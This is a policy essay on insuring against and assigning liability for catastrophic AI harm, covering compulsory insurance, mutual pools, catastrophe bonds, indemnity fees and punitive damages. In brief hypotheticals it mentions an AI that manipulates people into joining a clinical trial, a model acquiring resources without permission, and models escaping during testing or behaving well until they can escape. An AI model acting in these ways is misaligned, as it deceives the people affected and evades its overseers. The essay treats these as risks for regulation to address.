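Faure and Li wrote in response to the European Parliament's proposal for compulsory AI insurance. They warn that if the law accepts no alternative to insurance, insurers become "de facto licensors of AI". If no insurer will cover a particular use of AI, nobody can lawfully offer it, however great its benefits. They would therefore require insurance only after enough cover is available.

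They would also require evidence that the activity could cause serious damage and bankrupt the company responsible. They would not accept a legal label such as "high-risk" as proof. For example, the proposed EU AI Act classified software that selects job applicants as high-risk, but the software's mistakes would not necessarily bankrupt the company responsible.

Where a requirement is justified, Faure and Li would let companies choose among insurance, bank guarantees, bonds, their own reserves and other forms of security. They mention the mutual associations through which shipowners share liability for oil spills. Members of such a pool may know the business better than an ordinary insurer, and each has a reason to watch the others.

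Under Faure and Li's test, Anthropic would not need insurance against a $20 billion judgment, because it could pay one. Trout would still require the company to insure, because racing and overconfidence can make even a rich company careless. Weil's mandate also depends on an outsider that loses money if it misjudges the risk, which a developer relying on its own reserves would not have. But the shipowners' associations closely resemble Trout's mutual, and he disagrees with Faure and Li mainly over whether the law should leave companies a choice.

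Weil thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium. That is fair if the premium reflects the risk, but an insurer may also refuse coverage because it doesn't understand the technology. The compulsory pool would stop insurers from blocking the whole industry this way, but it would also weaken Weil's argument that prices can be trusted because insurers choose to risk their own money on them.

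If a legislator followed Faure and Li and required insurance only once a suitable insurer existed, developers could avoid the requirement by never forming a mutual. Setting a fixed date for creating the compulsory pool would remove that option.

### If startups cannot afford cover

At 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Insurers gave Trout those rates for smaller policies, so the real price could be higher, though a mutual might charge less. A $200 million premium would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, but twice the revenue of about $100 million that Trout reported for Cohere in 2025.

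Trout would exempt smaller developers or base their required cover on their level of activity. He also argues that banning captives would help smaller developers, because if the largest developers insured themselves, the remaining companies might be too few to attract an insurer.

An exemption for startups would leave out the companies most likely to be judgment-proof. Weil suggests amending the FRONTIER Act to include insurance, but the bill's main duties apply only to the largest developers. A threshold based on what a company's models can do would cover a small developer with a dangerous model without burdening every startup, but someone would have to test the models before deciding who must insure.

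### If one insurer covers the whole industry

Trout wants a single insurer because it would not have to share the benefits of its safety research with competitors. He cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. A monopoly might overcharge, so he suggests regulating its premiums or using a mutual insurer.

Under a negligence rule, however, a single insurer could have a reason to keep safety standards low. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If the insurer paid for a better safeguard and one developer adopted it, the other four could start to look careless, and the insurer would owe more on their claims. It would want every developer to meet the usual standard but might resist raising it. Strict liability largely removes this problem, because the developer pays whether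 or not it followed industry practice. Trout's mandate would therefore work much better if legislators changed the liability rule first.

A mutual could also be too lenient with its members, who elect its board. Each member would have a reason to stop the others from being reckless, since it would share the cost. But if all five thought a precaution was too slow or expensive, the mutual might not require it. This is more likely if founders are overconfident, as Trout argues. He expects the insurer's financial rating to help it resist pressure to charge too little, but that would work only if the rating agency could recognise an underpriced AI risk.

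The mutual might also delay or refuse cover for a new competitor. Trout hopes that government approval would protect cooperation on safety from antitrust law, but that protection would make it more important to let outsiders appeal against a refusal.

Weil's competing insurers would not all depend on one board, but a developer that disliked one insurer's conditions could look for a more lenient insurer every year. Weil makes the same complaint about verifiers. Unlike a verifier, a lenient insurer has to pay when an accident happens, though with rare catastrophes that may be long after it won the developer's business.

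### If insurance displaces regulation

Successful private oversight could discourage governments from building their own expertise in AI. Trout acknowledges this danger but argues that insurers can also support regulation. American car insurers, for example, lobbied for a law requiring airbags in new cars.

Insurers may also lobby to limit what their policyholders owe. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced them. This is only limited reassurance, because a mutual for frontier developers would represent a few very rich companies that share an interest in limiting liability.

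Weil says the government could oversee his system without AI expertise, because officials would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard conduct rules. But to choose a sensible minimum, they would need some idea of how much harm a developer could cause. He also wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. Those are the hardest risks to assess, so officials would need the expertise he says they lack.

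The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a dangerous reactor whatever its insurer thought, so nuclear insurers never had to manage the risk alone. Trout's 2024 paper says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. If legislators cut public testing because developers were insured, they would remove a check on the largest catastrophes, which insurers have the least financial reason to study.

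## Covering losses too large for insurers

Weil and Trout both accept that private insurance would run out far below the worst harm a frontier model could cause. Trout puts the limit for one company at about $20 billion. Weil put it at about $10 billion in AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. Four proposals would make developers take larger losses into account:

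| Proposal | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | Rival developers | After a catastrophe that costs more than the responsible developer can pay |
| Catastrophe bonds | The developer, then investors | Every year, then after a defined event |
| Risk-priced state indemnity | The developer, then the government | Before each training run, then after a disaster |
| Punitive damages for uncompensable risk | The developer | After a smaller accident that could have been much worse |

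### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay any damages that the developer responsible cannot. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover claims against a member that has failed. Nuclear operators similarly share losses through retrospective premiums, but the law limits what each operator can owe.

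A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a catastrophe costs $500 billion and the responsible developer can pay $200 billion, a little less than Anthropic now holds. If the developer's four rivals have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they split the remaining $300 billion by paying $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion.

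The rivals now have a reason to watch one another. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the rival with the largest share has an expected cost of $1.2 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut that cost by $600 million, so the rival could profitably develop the safeguard and give it away. Friedman expects developers to share such tools, agree on safety practices and accept outside audits. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

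The formula uses computing power, parameters and revenue, which measure a developer's size, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one with the same figures. To reward care, the formula would have to include something like audit results, but safeguards are hard to judge without past catastrophes to learn from.

Monitoring also requires rivals to see one another's unreleased models and security arrangements. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on safety. But developers that meet to discuss safety could also agree on prices, or on standards that a newcomer can't afford to meet. They would also share an interest in defeating victims' lawsuits, since each would pay part of any very large judgment. Legislators could limit the exemption to safety agreements that a regulator has approved.

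Moral hazard depends on when the rivals start paying. Under Friedman's simplest rule, the responsible developer must use up all its own money before they do. The developer in the example then has $200 billion at stake, and the safeguard saves it $1 billion a year. If its rivals took over at $50 billion, the safeguard would save it only $250 million a year. Friedman still sees a case for rivals sometimes paying earlier, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. The rivals could then lend the developer the money.

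A bigger weakness is that the rivals might also be unable to pay. Five developers with $200 billion each could raise $1 trillion, a sixteenth of the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. A catastrophe that frightened customers and investors away from AI could halve that sum when victims needed it. Weil has estimated that the largest harm companies could compensate would grow less than tenfold under joint liability. A limit on each rival's share would keep the companies from collapsing together, but it would leave victims with less.

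The scheme also has no effect unless a court first finds a developer liable. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for such harm. The bill would therefore complement Friedman's proposal, which leaves open how courts decide who is liable.

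### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond raises money before a disaster, so it doesn't depend on rivals' promises to pay, which may be worthless afterward. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of protection. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells $100 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe investments. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If the bonds' term ends without a disaster, the investors get their $100 million back. If an event meets the bonds' definition of a disaster, known as the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose that amount.

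Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, because the risk is so uncertain:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The developer would therefore pay a coupon of $10 million to $14 million a year. Reti and Weil propose adjusting the coupon using an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Without this adjustment, the bond would create moral hazard.

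If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million, or at most 2.5% of the $20 billion in Trout's test. Developers could afford much more, since $10 million is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue. Investor demand is the tighter limit. The whole catastrophe bond market was $67.6 billion in November, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* (2026). Bonds covering cyber risk are a tiny part of it, transferring about $800 million of risk (Geneva Association, 2026).

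Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so investors who held similar bonds for AI disasters could lose money on the bonds and their technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares.

Bonds are also an expensive use of capital. Each dollar of cover needs a dollar in the vehicle, whereas a reinsurer can hold one dollar against several disasters that are unlikely to happen together. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these deals, makes this point in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026). He also reports that only two of the four or five investor-backed liability deals he worked on in 2025 reached the market, which he blames partly on uncertainty about extreme losses. That uncertainty would be at least as great for AI liability.

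Some catastrophe bonds connected with AI may appear soon. Singh, in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*, describes plans for bonds that would provide up to $1 billion for a data centre or a group of them, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. These bonds would protect the building's owner and lenders, but would pay nothing to people harmed by a model running inside it.

### Defining the trigger

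The closest existing precedent is a bond that covers the reinsurer Hannover Re against cloud outages. It pays if certain cloud services in certain US regions stop working for longer than a set period, according to Araullo, in *Hannover Re partners up for cloud outage cat bond*. A firm called Parametrix monitors the services and decides whether an outage triggers payment. The first bond provided $13.75 million, and the 2026 version provides $35 million, Artemis reports. Outsiders can easily check whether a cloud service is working but would struggle to check whether an AI developer has lost control of a model.

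A court judgment would be a more accurate trigger for AI, but victims might wait years for it while investors' money remained locked up. A measurable event would trigger payment faster. Reti and Weil give the example of a model that acquires more than a certain amount of resources without permission. The bond would then pay out even if that model did no harm. It could also pay nothing after a criminal with an ordinary account used another model to shut down a power grid, because the attack might not meet the definition.

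A third possibility is for the bond to pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a certain sum. This avoids disputes over which developer was responsible, although somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. It also weakens each developer's incentive to prevent accidents, because a rival's accident could trigger the payment. Reti and Weil think early bonds might combine two triggers, moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

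The market might not correct a trigger that was too narrow. Investors keep their money when a bond doesn't pay out, and a developer that sponsors the bond only because the law requires it would welcome the lower coupon that comes with a narrow trigger. A regulator would therefore have to approve the trigger on behalf of the victims.

The wording that reassures investors in cyber bonds can also leave large losses uncovered. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should withstand the effects of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. These bonds pay only when a single event causes very high losses. If AI agents carried out 10,000 unrelated attacks costing $1 million each, losses would total $10 billion, but a bond that started paying at $500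 million per event would pay nothing.

Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they did not understand the trigger or did not trust the safety index, so a failed sale would be hard to interpret.

### Charging developers before they train a model

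Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as the insurer. Developers would have to pay it a fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, and it would cover their liability for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. The fee would equal the probability of each type of disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Officials would estimate the harm, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probability in regular surveys.

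A survey normally gives experts little reason to think hard or answer honestly. The government can't reward the most accurate forecasts of a catastrophe, because the catastrophe may never happen, and if it does, there may be nobody left to pay. Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, so nobody needs to know the truth to calculate the scores.

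Each expert answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is:

ln(share of experts who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose experts are asked whether a planned training run has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a particular disaster. Each has examined their own evidence. They all start out believing that yes and no are equally likely, and that 60% of experts would find signs of danger if the answer were yes and 20% if it were no. An expert who finds such signs now thinks yes is three times as likely as no, and so predicts that 50% of experts found them. An expert who finds none predicts that 33% did.

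If 60% of the experts do find signs of danger and everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 43% | +0.34 |
| No | 40% | 56% | −0.34 |

The rule uses a geometric average, so the predictions do not add up to 100%. If only 20% had found signs of danger, "yes" would have scored −0.59 and "no" +0.24.

An expert who found signs of danger doesn't know which of these situations will occur but thinks the first is three times as likely. That expert expects to score 0.11 for answering "yes" and −0.19 for answering "no". An expert who found no signs of danger expects 0.05 for "no" and −0.28 for "yes". Both expect to score highest by telling the truth, if they expect the others to do so too. People who hold a view take this as evidence that others do too, so they expect the view to be more common than everyone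 else predicts. Another part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

Developers have a strong reason to lie, because a low estimate could save them far more in fees than the survey pays. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, and include far more independent experts than developers in the survey. A developer would then gain nothing directly by understating the risk, but it could exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Developers could also collude to give low answers. Trout would fine them for this, reward whistleblowers and ban private polls of the experts just before the survey.

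Honest answers can still be wrong, and experts disagree widely about the danger. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. If such an event would do $100 trillion of harm and the risk were spread evenly over 1,000 training runs, the fee for each run would be $5 billion at a 5% risk and $25 billion at 25%. Trout acknowledges that researchers need to test the scoring rule further.

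### Why the fee works when nobody can be compensated

If a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $100 trillion of harm, the fee is $100 million. A $20 million safeguard that halves the risk would cut the fee by $50 million, so the developer would gain by buying it. The developer makes this decision before the run starts, so the fee improves safety even if the disaster would leave the government unable to pay anyone. A free backstop would reduce safety instead. Economists call a fee like this, equal to the expected harm to others, a Pigouvian tax.

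An indemnity fee encourages developers to adopt a safeguard only if the safeguard lowers the fee. Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for indemnity, because officials set them by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed number. Operators could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Unless experts also judged each developer's precautions, his scheme would have the same flaw.

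Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a matching rule called quadratic financing. The government adds up the square roots of the private contributions to a project and squares the result to get the project's total funding. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which the government provides $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million, the government contributes nothing. The rule favours research that many developers find useful, but a single developer could get matching money by posing as several.

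If the government spent the fees on research as they came in, that money would not be available to victims, and taxpayers would have to cover most of the losses from a compensable AI disaster.

### Punishing a near miss

Weil would use the courts to make developers pay for the same risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages because a developer that released such a deceptive system also risked a much larger disaster, for which nobody could have collected compensation.

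Consider a practice with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of doing $100 trillion of harm and a 1% chance of a related accident that costs $200 million. The expected uncompensable harm is $100 million a year. Courts can charge for it only when the smaller accident happens, so they must divide by 1%:

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

The developer would pay this on top of the $200 million. A 1% chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, the same as Trout's fee for that risk.

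Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for sharing the award among victims of several accidents:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the victim's punitive award, N is the expected uncompensable harm, CP is the victim's ordinary damages and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. In the example, CT is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, so CP ÷ CT is 100 and the award is again $10 billion. Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. That would be a mistake in this example, because CT would rise to $200 million and the award would fall to $100 million, making the developer's expected cost only $1 million a year.

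The last part of the formula measures how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when the victim's expected harm falls by 1%, and EA is the average of this figure across all compensable harms. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Weil considers this part very important, because developers might otherwise learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

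### When the award is too large to collect

Punitive damages can be limited by the same judgment-proof problem they are supposed to solve. Anthropic could pay a $10 billion award, but a developer with $2 billion could not, so most of the award would not affect that developer's decisions.

Insurance may not help, because many states, including California and New York, restrict or forbid insuring punitive damages, usually on the grounds that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. But an insurer that will never pay the award has no reason to include the risk in the premium. Legislators who wanted both punitive damages and insurance to discourage catastrophic risks would have to exempt these awards from those restrictions.

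The award grows as near misses become rarer. In the example there are 10,000 accidents for every catastrophe. If there were only 100, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Weil explains that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harm up to 1,000 times the most that companies can insure. If companies can insure up to $20 billion, that limit is $20 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would be $200 billion. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to escape might cause no near misses before a catastrophe.

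American law is a further obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks such awards are more likely to come through legislation. But the Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary ones, and the Supreme Court has said few awards above a single-digit ratio will be acceptable. The award in the example is 50 times the ordinary damages. An award of nine times the ordinary damages would be $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of the amount needed to create the incentive.

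Juries would have to choose between experts with very different estimates of the risk. Trout expects their awards to be so unpredictable that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average. This is true for a developer that can pay any award, but not for one with limited assets. If juries award $1 billion half the time and $19 billion the other half, the average is $10 billion. A developer with $10 billion would pay only $5.5 billion on average, because it can't pay the larger award in full.

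### What a regulator must do beforehand

None of these schemes could compensate anyone for human extinction. If the courts collapsed, victims could not enforce a judgment against a developer or its rivals. A bond might pay out automatically, but the payment would be useful only if banks still worked and the victims could be found.

Trout's fee, a bond's coupon, and punitive damages for a near miss can still influence developers because they are paid before the disaster. But a developer that expects large enough profits will pay and carry on. Anthropic earns $100 million in about 13 hours, so the fee in the example would not stop it from training a valuable model. If the experts had underestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, the fee should have been $100 billion, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

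Some economic theory also supports regulating extreme risks directly. Chen models an AI product that can cause both ordinary accidents and harm too large for the company to be held fully liable. Making the company pay more than ordinary accidents actually cost can improve the outcome. But when the company can do research aimed specifically at the extreme risk, liability cannot produce the best result, and a regulation that limits the risk can do better.

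A regulator would need to set a limit on catastrophic risk that developers could not exceed at any price, and have the power to stop a developer that did. Weil suggests considering approval rules like those of the US Food and Drug Administration if near misses prove unlikely. A drug company must produce evidence of safety before selling a drug, and an AI developer could have to do the same before releasing a model. Approval before release would be too late for a model that escapes during testing, so the regulator would also have to check containment and security before training begins, and again as the model becomes more capable.

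Weil doubts that regulators know enough to write rules that would guarantee safety. An approval system at least lets them refuse permission when a developer's evidence is poor, though they still need the expertise to recognise poor evidence. The system would also have to apply to models that governments build, because the law often shields governments from lawsuits and, as Weil points out, officials usually respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.
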